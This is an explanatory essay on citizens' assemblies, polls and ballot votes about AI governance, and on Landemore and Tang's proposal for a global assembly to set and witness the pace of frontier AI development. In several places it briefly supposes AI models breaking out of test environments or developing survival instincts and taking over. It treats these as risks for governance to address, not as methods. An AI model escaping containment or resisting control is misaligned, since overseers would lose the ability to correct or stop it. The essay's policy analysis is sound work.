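The assembly could choose five issues and survey respondents only two, so some less popular subjects got in, as expected. But the assembly surprisingly left out uncontrolled AI, which four times as many respondents had chosen as had chosen equal access, an issue it included.

The assembly came closest in its preamble, where participants wrote that AI was perhaps developing too quickly for politics and asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. But they mainly worried that people would become dependent on AI or lose the choice not to use it. A rule based on that concern would do little about a model that breaks out of a test environment.

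One possible explanation is that learning about AI made participants less worried about losing control. The 39 who filled in a questionnaire at the end reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. The assembly had no control group, but participants in the Norwegian deliberative poll also became more favourable to AI, while the control group there hardly changed. The Swiss change is therefore probably not just a result of that month's news.

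But people can view AI in general more favourably and still hold any view of frontier risk. A simpler explanation is that the lessons apparently did not cover frontier risk, although the questionnaire did. EPFL's account of the four days mentions no session on loss of control or on weapons that could kill very many people. Participants may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about models that foreign companies build, or the 40 may have been less worried than the 734 to begin with. EPFL did not publish the 40 members' survey answers, and it does not say which theme they dropped on the third day.

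### An organiser with a stake

EPFL organised and hosted the assembly, funded it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, and supplied its main teacher. The participants then asked politicians to guarantee lasting funds for AI research. Their examples included EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL researchers helped build.

The organiser seems to have got the result it wanted, though the participants may have reached the same view on their own. In the survey, 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies such as Google and OpenAI. People with those opinions might well prefer public money to go to universities.

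Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and the facilitators' at 10.1, which organisers can cite as evidence that the process was fair. The scores are good evidence that nobody felt pushed, but much weaker evidence that the programme was balanced, because participants could judge only the speakers they heard. If nobody explains why some researchers fear losing control of AI, a newcomer has no way of knowing that a speaker is missing.

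### Forty Americans and general-purpose AI

In October 2023, the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the experiment about the arrival of human-level AI, ran the first national assembly on AI in the United States with the Center for New Democratic Processes. In the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, 40 residents of 21 states met by video for eight days.

According to Syracuse University's *Who Gets to Govern AI?*, the organisers selected participants from 2,000 survey respondents to reflect the population. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with Zhang before the event, lists what she planned to offer them for 40 hours of work: a stipend, fast internet, a loaned laptop and help with childcare. This support makes it easier for people with little money or time to accept, though it doesn't make anyone interested in AI.

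Eight computer scientists and AI ethics specialists gave evidence on how AI works, how the law then treated it, and systems that use search histories, health records, facial images and administrative data. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that participants held individual users responsible for misusing AI, but more of them wanted to hold the organisations that develop or deploy it accountable when it causes harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was at fault. They also agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is technically correct.

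One conclusion also applies to frontier AI. Participants judged general AI systems riskier than single-task ones because a system that can do many things can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. They reached this view although most of the teaching concerned particular uses. The same reasoning supports testing frontier models for many kinds of danger before release. However, the examples Syracuse University gives are all present harms: wrong medical advice, deepfakes and chatbots that gain influence over lonely users.

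There is little evidence about how much participants learned. Zhang planned to measure their knowledge before and after the assembly, but in her article she reports only that by the end nearly all felt able to tell someone what AI is and does. It is unclear how many felt able to do this on the first day, or how many would have given a correct explanation.

### Eleven people at the Bletchley summit

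In early November 2023, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside it, included a People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data, an organisation that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, convened the panel of 11 people for four days. The Sortition Foundation selected them at random to reflect the country in age, gender, ethnicity and the kind of place they lived in. Unlike the Swiss lottery, the selection also took account of how familiar people were with AI.

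The panel members went to Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. Tennison and Davies, who organised the panel, recall in *Let's give people power over AI* that the main emotion at the start was fear. Then the members found that ChatGPT's knowledge stopped at a certain date and that it could not answer questions about that day's weather. Perhaps counterintuitively, the organisers write, people felt more hopeful about AI's possible uses once they understood the limits of current systems.

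The organisers observed that this lesson about AI's current limitations reassured people, as sceptics of such lessons would expect, but they gave no numbers. A facilitator quoted in AI Fringe's report on the event was more cautious, saying that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears.

Many chatbots can now search the web, so anyone who became less afraid because ChatGPT had no access to current information has reason to reconsider. The members also learned that a generative AI system is a model trained on data its maker has chosen, and any hope based on that fact has held up better.

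The panel became more hopeful but still cared about frontier risk. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the points panel members raised when they reviewed the week on the last morning. They were glad that the summit's declaration had recognised the importance of AI safety. They wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists and AI's current harms, particularly through social media. They also wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

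After seeing a chatbot fail, the 11 participants still asked for more attention to both present harms and mass-casualty weapons. A sceptic would have expected the failure to make them lose interest in dangers like those weapons. The participants also called for a global governing body for AI and, according to AI Fringe, for laws with real consequences for companies that break them.

The difference from the Swiss assembly probably stems largely from what each group heard. The British members had followed a government summit on the safety of the most advanced models, while the Swiss had spent four days on other topics. That would explain why the British asked about weapons of mass destruction and the Swiss about copyright, though two small groups are not enough to prove it.

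The British review also partly addresses the worry about organisers choosing the experts. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) says the Fringe was meant to discuss AI's current effects on society rather than only existential harms. Its audience still noticed what was missing. Other assemblies could easily ask participants what they had wanted to hear more about, although this check works only for subjects that people already know exist.

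A group of 11 is too small to include every important opinion. If one person in ten holds a view and the selection is random, the chance that nobody in the group holds it is:

11 members: 0.9¹¹ = 31%

40 members: 0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5%

AI Fringe's report concedes that no one group can speak for the whole public and that the members did not agree on everything. It argues that their contributions were still valuable because people who knew little about AI on Monday were making points by Friday that the debate would otherwise have lacked.

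In one session, someone told the panel that ordinary people can't understand AI. Janet, a panel member, replied that they could still ask what AI's value is and whether society wants it. Connected by Data similarly argues that the members quickly saw what AI might do to their jobs, families and neighbours, even though they did not learn how to code an algorithm.

That reply is strong when the question is whether a school should use AI, because parents know things about schools that engineers do not. It is weaker for frontier risk, because nobody learns from daily life whether a developer can contain its next model. People can still say how much danger they would accept in return for faster medical research, as long as someone explains the danger to them.

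Organising all this took six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins, whose company ran the deliberation, had worried that this was too fast to apply the method properly. She said afterwards that she had kept to its principles and that the speed had given the group momentum.

### When governance beats every particular risk

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the largest exercise of 2023. In June, 1,000 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, income and region ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public. A website showed them two statements at a time, and they chose the one they preferred or added their own. Participants were not taught anything, so the exercise cannot show whether learning changes opinions, but it is the only one of the four that let people rank frontier risk against other concerns.

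The organisers sorted the 136 statements into 15 categories and compared the categories' average scores. Oversight came first, followed by public understanding and governance, all of which concern how society handles risks in general. Misuse came next, making it the highest-ranked specific risk. Complaints about heavy-handed regulation came last. The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about specific risks.

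The way people voted could produce this result even if everybody cared most about a specific risk. Suppose that one voter fears job losses, a second fears false news and a third fears weapons. Each puts her own fear first and good oversight second, and has no preference between the other two. Oversight then beats every risk by two votes to one, so it wins 67% of its votes. Each risk gets a third of the votes against oversight and half of those against each other risk:

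(1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 44%

Oversight comes out well ahead, although none of the three ranked it first, so the finding may describe a compromise among people with different fears. It would be just as useful to a legislator, since people who disagree about what is dangerous could still support the same regulator. But it isn't evidence that people don't mind which risks the regulator looks at.

Frontier risk ranked higher here than in the tests of campaign messages, where extinction came last. A category called "Advanced AI", which included systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came third among the 11 kinds of risk, behind misuse and poor performance but ahead of social and economic effects and unequal treatment. The two results can both be right, because people may want someone to deal with a danger without wanting to sign a petition about it.

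Voters were much less keen on the statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons". It scored 35, the third lowest score, while the top statement scored 67. Voters may have found the comparison extreme. The statement also reads oddly as the end of a sentence that begins with "I want to make sure", which could have lost it votes.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, which gave them a good deal of influence over the results. On the other hand, participants had written all five of the most popular ones. If the two kinds of statement had been equally popular, the chance of that would have been:

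44/136 × 43/135 × 42/134 × 41/133 × 40/132 ≈ 0.3%

The results therefore included more than the organisers' own ideas. The moderation rules mattered more for what the exercise could show about frontier development. The organisers removed statements they considered impossible to act on, giving as an example one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". As a result, participants who wanted companies to stop developing AI could vote for oversight but not for a halt.

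Six participants later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. They were keen volunteers, as the organisers had contacted the first few people who said they were interested and checked that they were serious. Several worried about relying too much on AI. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has made people worse at remembering routes, and said she could see herself becoming dependent. Another feared that AI would one day make better decisions than people and that governments would follow it, leaving people without control over their own lives, a loss of control that would not require any AI system to escape its restrictions.

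A third participant had thought he could teach his chatbot, but found out during the conversation that chatbots do not generally learn directly from what their users tell them. He asked why this information was not public. The organisers noted that even people who used chatbots every day felt they did not understand them.

### Independent oversight, openness and another meeting

Participants in these exercises heard different evidence from different speakers, yet some of their requests were very similar. They did not want AI companies to judge their own conduct. The Americans preferred agencies and courts, the Swiss wanted an independent audit body, and the British wanted binding law. Participants asked for transparency just as regularly, with proposals ranging from labels on human work to the British panel's flight recorder for AI models, which would record what a model did so that investigators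 could examine it after something went wrong.

It is less clear that the lessons led to these requests. In the Swiss survey, before respondents had heard from any experts, 70% already wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 90% wanted AI systems to tell people when they are talking to a machine. The assembly made a real contribution by turning a general wish for regulation into requests for an office, an audit body and a tax, but it may not have made anyone want more regulation than before.

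Participants also tend to ask for more public participation. The British panel wanted the government to keep the panel going, and pointed out that citizens already make serious decisions on juries. The Swiss participants proposed citizens' assemblies, among other bodies, to check how politicians carry out an AI strategy. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended permanent forums for public input, though its staff, not the 1,000 voters, wrote that recommendation.

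A Belgian panel also wanted more public involvement, which makes it less likely that such requests simply reflect the organisers' aims. Connected by Data, Demoscan and the Collective Intelligence Project all exist to give the public more of a say, but the Belgian panel was organised by the country's foreign ministry, which does not campaign for public participation. Belgium's EU Council presidency (2024), in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, reports on the panel's 60 members, who were drawn by lot and met over three weekends from February to April 2024. They demanded that decision makers follow up on their work, and hoped citizens would become more involved in issues that affect their lives and require important ethical choices. They also warned that a few mostly non-European companies were deciding the direction of AI.

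Perhaps people who have given up three weekends want the result to count. They may also have been more interested in politics than the general public before they joined. EPFL noted that the 40 members of its assembly voted regularly in popular votes.

Many of the recommendations are too general for anyone to tell whether a government has followed them. For example, the British panel asked for "stakeholders acting with transparency at all times", which no company would say it opposed. The panel also drew red lines, which are listed in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023). One of them, that AI must not replace judges or jurors, is specific enough to check whether a government has followed it.

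Some vagueness in an assembly's recommendations is defensible. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to setting out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that they can also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would leave technical diagnosis to specialists, because it requires speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance.

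On this view, nobody should blame the Swiss for not writing a test for frontier models. But Xiyue thinks assemblies are best at saying how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Swiss nor the other groups did that. They asked for AI that serves people and rules that protect them, but seldom said what they would give up in return. A 2026 proposal to let an assembly set the pace of frontier development would require it to make that choice.

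### What the recipients did

OpenAI is the only addressee of these recommendations known to have replied in writing, and it had agreed to do so before the voting began. The Collective Intelligence Project calls such an organization a "committed audience". OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended the roundtable and wrote a reply for the published report. In the reply, it agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way, such as a network of outside testers and grants to ten teams working on democratic input. OpenAI said it would advance research in line with the recommendations but did not name a decision that the public's ranking had changed.

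Besides research, the organisers had asked, among other things, for companies to monitor AI's effects after release, show that they enforce their own rules on misuse, and share data on how people use their models. The reply set no date for any of these three measures.

In Britain, the warmest response came from industry. Antony Walker, deputy head of the trade association TechUK, told the panel that its presentation was the most important event of his week. TechUK then had two panel members open its ethics conference in December, and in January members also joined discussions about AI in education. The panel kept meeting online every month, but the organisers promised support only until the end of March 2024, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

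There is no documented reply from the British government, which hosted the summit and would have had to carry out several of the recommendations. In March 2024, Connected by Data still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as one of the challenges ahead. It also acknowledged that a short review like this may give citizens a voice without making them decision makers.

No one receiving the American assembly's results had promised to do anything with them. Zhang planned to publish a report, distribute it to policymakers and present it in Washington. Brookings (2023) hosted the presentation on 13 December 2023, where some participants described their experience and experts discussed what the results meant for policymakers and the industry. There is no record of any agency or legislator acting on the results. Two months after the presentation, Zhang urged federal agencies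 to explore using such assemblies themselves and recommended public funding to keep them independent of companies.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the Swiss proposals as a "compass for policymakers". EPFL published the proposals in February 2026 and said the next steps were to circulate them and look for ways to bring them into political debate. EPFL reports no response from the federal government or parliament, although two members of parliament had helped teach the participants. Salathé hopes to repeat the exercise in all of Switzerland's language regions.

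## Routes from public judgement to control of frontier developers

The citizens' assemblies could only make recommendations, but on 3 November 2026 American voters made decisions about the AI industry that are legally binding in some places. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on restricting the construction of data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters sided against the data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

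### What the data-centre votes decided

The measures listed in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include bans, limits on power use, referendums on the zoning of particular sites, votes on agreements with developers, and advisory questions. Ohio had 21 of them, more than half. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and that five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres altogether.

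Voters told reporters they worried about water, electricity, the land data centres take up, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists concerns about local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. The news outlet Capital B found that some opponents also cited utility bills and air pollution.

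None of these reasons concerns frontier risk. Some voters may have had it in mind, but residents who fear human extinction and residents kept awake by cooling fans would have voted the same way. An exit poll on voters' reasons could distinguish them. The 41 places were also not a random sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a data centre.

Polls covering more people found similar opinions. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. The pause question is closer to frontier risk, but it combines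 two kinds of pause, so someone concerned only about data-centre construction could agree with it.

If enough places voted to refuse data centres, the resulting shortage of computing power would slow the training of new models, whatever the voters' reasons. But a company that loses one site can often build in the next county, and a shortage would hold back hospital software as well as models that can break into networks. The votes also don't give anyone the power to test a model or stop its release.

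Elections offer a less direct route. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful campaign for the Senate in Ohio. A senator elected partly because of electricity bills will also vote on frontier rules, but his voters have told him little about which rules they want. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Audrey Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly writes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals.

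### A shared slowdown as a stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposes a more direct route, through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs.

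Their proposal followed calls for a slowdown from inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In a speech transcribed by SayIt (2026), a public archive of speeches and interviews, Tang quotes the letter's request that the American government support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, while Elon Musk replied only that Amodei was right.

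Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement does not end the race among companies or the race between Washington and Beijing, because the competitors in each fear one another. The two races are connected because American companies and officials often oppose binding rules on the grounds that China would win if the United States slowed down. That argument would lose its force if China slowed down too.

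Landemore and Tang think such a race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

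The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on alone. The following illustrative payoffs to one country fit that description, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

A country that is sure its rival will slow down does best to slow down too, since 4 is more than 3. If it is sure the rival will race, it does best to race. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is better when:

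4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so p > 2/3

A country that puts the probability at 60% will therefore race, although both countries would prefer the shared slowdown. Trust is harder still to achieve in a larger group. If a slowdown among five developers fails when any one of them leaves, and each developer thinks every other has an independent 90% chance of staying, the chance that all four others stay is:

0.9⁴ = 66%

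That is just under two thirds, so with the same payoffs all five would race.

### When the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma

The argument depends on the table's payoff of 3 for racing alone. If that payoff were 5, each country would race even if it fully trusted the other. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. Whether a government agrees depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

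Suppose that a lead is worth 10 to a country, a safe shared slowdown is worth 6 and a catastrophe is worth −90. If racing causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, racing alone is worth, on average:

10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r

At r = 1%, racing is worth 9, so the country would abandon a slowdown even if its rival kept to it. The two choices are equally good at r = 4%, and by r = 10% racing is worth nothing, so the country would keep to the slowdown. Two governments with identical values could therefore be in different games because one thinks the danger is ten times as large.

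Public judgement of frontier risk may therefore affect the race. A government has less reason to value a slowdown if its voters wrongly believe that AI's current limitations will last, and it may give up a lead for too little in return if they overestimate the danger.

President Trump's public position doesn't fit the assumption that everyone would prefer a shared slowdown. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. He may want the lead more than a shared slowdown, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma for his government. But he might also say this in a stag hunt, where he would prefer a shared slowdown but expect China to cheat.

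### Why inspections would need a credible witness

Landemore and Tang say that a slowdown needs both verification and a witness whom every side believes. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide verification, because they would see inside the companies and could report whether each was keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less.

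The earlier payoffs can show how much a witness's independence matters. A country gives its rival a 60% chance of keeping to a slowdown, and then an evaluator reports that the rival is keeping to it. Suppose that the evaluator clears an honest rival 90% of the time. If the evaluator depends on the rival, it also clears a cheat 80% of the time, and the country should now believe that the rival is honest with probability:

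0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 63%

If an independent evaluator clears a cheat only 20% of the time, the probability becomes:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 87%

Only the second report raises trust above the two thirds that the country needs before it will slow down.

An assembly's members would have little reason to protect any one company, which may make them more believable than evaluators the company hired. But they can't inspect a model themselves, so they would miss any secret training run that the evaluators missed. The assembly's independence would therefore help most if it could choose the evaluators, decide what they look for, and publish their findings without a company's permission. China's developers would also have to let the evaluators in, and the September promises came from two American companies.

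As a witness, the assembly would report whether companies and countries were keeping to an agreed pace. According to the proposal's title, it would also set that pace, a much larger power. Landemore and Tang argue that players get out of a stag hunt through assurance rather than coercion, so neither task requires the assembly to command an army or run a world regulator. They do not want to put frontier AI under a single world power.

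In a Japanese television interview summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation, which people know to be safe, should keep accelerating, while the computing power meant for systems beyond anyone's understanding should go to safer uses. An assembly following this advice would have to decide which models are beyond anyone's understanding.

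### Can people set an acceptable risk without knowing the risk?

Xiyue proposes that assemblies judge acceptable risk and leave technical diagnosis to specialists. The essay cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as an example of an assembly doing its proper job. The convention turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies while considering who should bear the burden.

The French members started with a target, but an assembly on frontier AI would have to choose its own, without an agreed estimate of the danger to base it on.

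An assembly's members could set a limit on risk before anyone had measured it. They might accept at most a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and leave specialists to say which policies met that limit. If the assembly trusted LEAP's median expert forecasts, it would accept slow progress, with a forecast risk of 0.08%, and reject rapid progress, with a forecast risk of 1%.

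If it instead trusted a sceptic who gave rapid progress a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, it would accept both. If it trusted a pessimist who gave even slow progress a 2% chance, it would reject both. The members' values would be the same in all three cases, so their choice of expert would determine the decision. LEAP's forecasts also do not estimate what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, because a world in which progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways.

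The assembly would also have to say how sure the specialists must be. Developers and regulators are considering safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says these arguments often lead to a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a system poses no unacceptable risk, but that such a claim often cannot be made without qualification. The paper therefore examines how much confidence should accompany the claim.

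That confidence can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose that an assembly allows a model a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safety case puts the chance at 0.01%. Evaluators are 95% confident that the argument is sound, but think the chance would be 5% if it were not. The overall chance is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.26%

The model is over the limit almost entirely because the argument might be wrong. How much doubt to tolerate is a question of values, but members could hardly answer it without learning how often such arguments fail.

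They would also need to know what a slowdown could achieve before they chose a limit. If a delay would cost a million lives by postponing medical advances, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people, then someone who simply counts lives should support the delay if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than:

1 million / 1 billion = 0.1 percentage points

Other people might reasonably give extra weight to the survival of humanity, or to patients who are ill now. An assembly can settle disagreements of this kind as well as anyone. But whether the delay would lower the chance by 0.1 points is a technical question, and a member who has no idea of the answer can't say whether the delay is worth it.

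An assembly that doesn't know the size of the risk can state its values, but it can't work out from them how fast development should go. It could do more by writing conditional instructions based on events instead of probabilities. For example, it might say that if a model breaks out of a test environment, its developer must stop training more capable models until independent evaluators have explained how it happened. Members could agree on this even if they disagreed about the chance of extinction. They would still need specialists to tell them which events are warnings, and to revise the list as models improve.

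Members of an assembly on frontier AI might struggle to follow expert advice, since most American participants in the 2023 Meta forum still could not say how chatbots work after a weekend on the subject. The assembly would need more time, and its organisers would have to test whether members could explain why the experts disagreed.

### Speed and representation

The longer an assembly spends learning, the more likely its rules are to be out of date when it sets them. Kornbluh cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. An assembly that took a year to prepare might set rules for models that companies had already replaced.

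Landemore had proposed a faster process in August, when she called for a global public consultation on AI. In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already made the case for choosing citizens by lottery. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* still prefers meetings in as many countries as possible that lead to a global assembly, but she thinks there may not be enough time. She therefore proposes three stages:

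- Within months, AI models would interview a very large number of people and draft a short statement of what they want AI to do and never do.
- People would then discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it.

If time ran out, there would at least be a first draft. Anthropic has shown that the interviews are possible. In one week in 2025, its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. But it asked them how they used AI and what they hoped for, and none of them had to learn about frontier risk and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a slowdown.

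Tang's experience in Taiwan suggests that AI can speed up the later stages too. In an assembly on fake content online, an AI system facilitated more than 40 virtual tables of ten people. It showed transcripts, encouraged quiet participants and limited interruptions. According to an account transcribed by SayIt, a report that usually takes days was ready the same day. This saves time at the end of an assembly, but not on choosing its members, briefing them or persuading governments to listen.

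The Taiwanese assembly also had a rule that would matter in a debate about stopping AI. Each table had to find something that all ten people could live with, and Tang explains that the most drastic proposals therefore never got beyond the table. Suppose that 70% of people could live with a halt to frontier development and that discussion changed nobody's mind. The chance that all ten people at a randomly chosen table could live with it would be:

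0.7¹⁰ = 3%

With 44 tables, only one or two would put forward a halt, even with a large majority in favour. The rule would block a proposal to remove all safeguards in the same way. It is a good way to find common ground, but it would favour moderate proposals regardless of how great the danger was.

Using AI to run the discussion also creates a conflict of interest. The fastest version of Landemore's plan relies on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the September proposal requires an assembly to be independent of the frontier companies. Landemore admits that a document made this way would have limited legitimacy, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values in AI models' output were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Weinberg (2026) argues more generally that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern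 deliberation that involves AI.

Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. That is a fair reason to start with an imperfect draft, but a weaker one for using it to decide how fast frontier AI is developed, because an error there might leave no chance of correction.

Governments might not trust a global assembly as a witness even if its members were chosen by a perfectly random lottery. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 17% in China, so an assembly of 100 would have around four American members and 17 Chinese ones. American officials might object to those numbers and might also doubt that members living under an authoritarian government could speak freely. Giving the two countries equal seats would address the objection to the numbers but make the assembly less representative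 of humanity.

In early 2025, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, was sceptical of a global assembly on AI and argued for local and regional deliberation. Deliberation at that scale suits decisions about schools or data centres better than it suits a race between countries to develop AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the method itself. It argues that researchers pay too much attention to randomly chosen groups that meet for a limited time, and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. The fate of earlier recommendations supports this objection, because others have to keep up the pressure once an assembly disbands.

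### Secret evidence and enforcement

Tang responds to official secrecy by arguing that checks on AI must be open, so that people can verify what a system is doing. This conflicts with the American arrangements, where the threshold for examining a model is classified. It also conflicts with Xiyue's warning that sharing some technical information with an assembly would be dangerous.

Part of the conflict is avoidable. Members could learn how often a model broke into a test network without learning how, and they could see a threshold without seeing the tests. Evidence from spies that a rival country was cheating would be harder to show them. They would then have to trust a government, which an independent witness was supposed to make unnecessary.

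A company or country could also ignore the assembly. Landemore compares the constitution that her three stages would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She thinks those who refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and be excluded from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. She concedes that many signatories violate the Declaration daily, but considers a weak norm better than none.

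The comparison fits poorly with her reason for hurrying, because a declaration that gains influence over decades offers little protection if the dangerous period comes within a few years. The threat over chips is also weakest against the United States, whose companies design many of the most advanced chips. It might work better on European governments, which depend on others for chips and computing power.

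In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because an unconstrained rival will overtake whoever stops first. Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Companies had been slow to replace harmful refrigerants, and investors forced managers to switch only after the protocol set a date. The example supports shared rules with a deadline, which an assembly could recommend but governments would have to agree to.

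Another proposal relies on the government's existing power to choose its contractors. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests that a randomly selected council of citizens choose a small set of constitutions for AI models, which are documents setting out the values and directives that guide a model's behavior. Only companies that adopted one of these constitutions could get federal contracts, so refusing would cost a company money. However, the council would not control how fast companies build better models, and a developer could give up government work if racing paid more.

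Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan congressional commission of public officials and private experts. She points to the commissions that rethought the government's role after the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. She also wants some immediate steps, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies. The commission would be closer to lawmakers than a global assembly would be, but it would include ordinary citizens only if Congress added them. It could not reassure China by itself, though it could show that the United States was prepared to impose binding rules on its own companies.

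### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Landemore sees the United Nations as the natural body to convene the global assembly at the end of her process. Campaigners have been working for some time to give citizens a place there. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (September 2024) set out five options, including regional panels to comment on scientific reports or global summits, and a transnational assembly chosen by lottery, with community assemblies alongside it.

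The campaign that followed, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and to give people affected by local decisions about AI a say in them. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and about 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

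By July 2026, the campaign had released a white paper and reported on events in Geneva. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with practical steps to support a citizens' track. In September it held online workshops, and scheduled others in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The UN is not known to have given the track a formal role or promised to answer its recommendations. The campaign's published goals do not mention the pace of frontier development.
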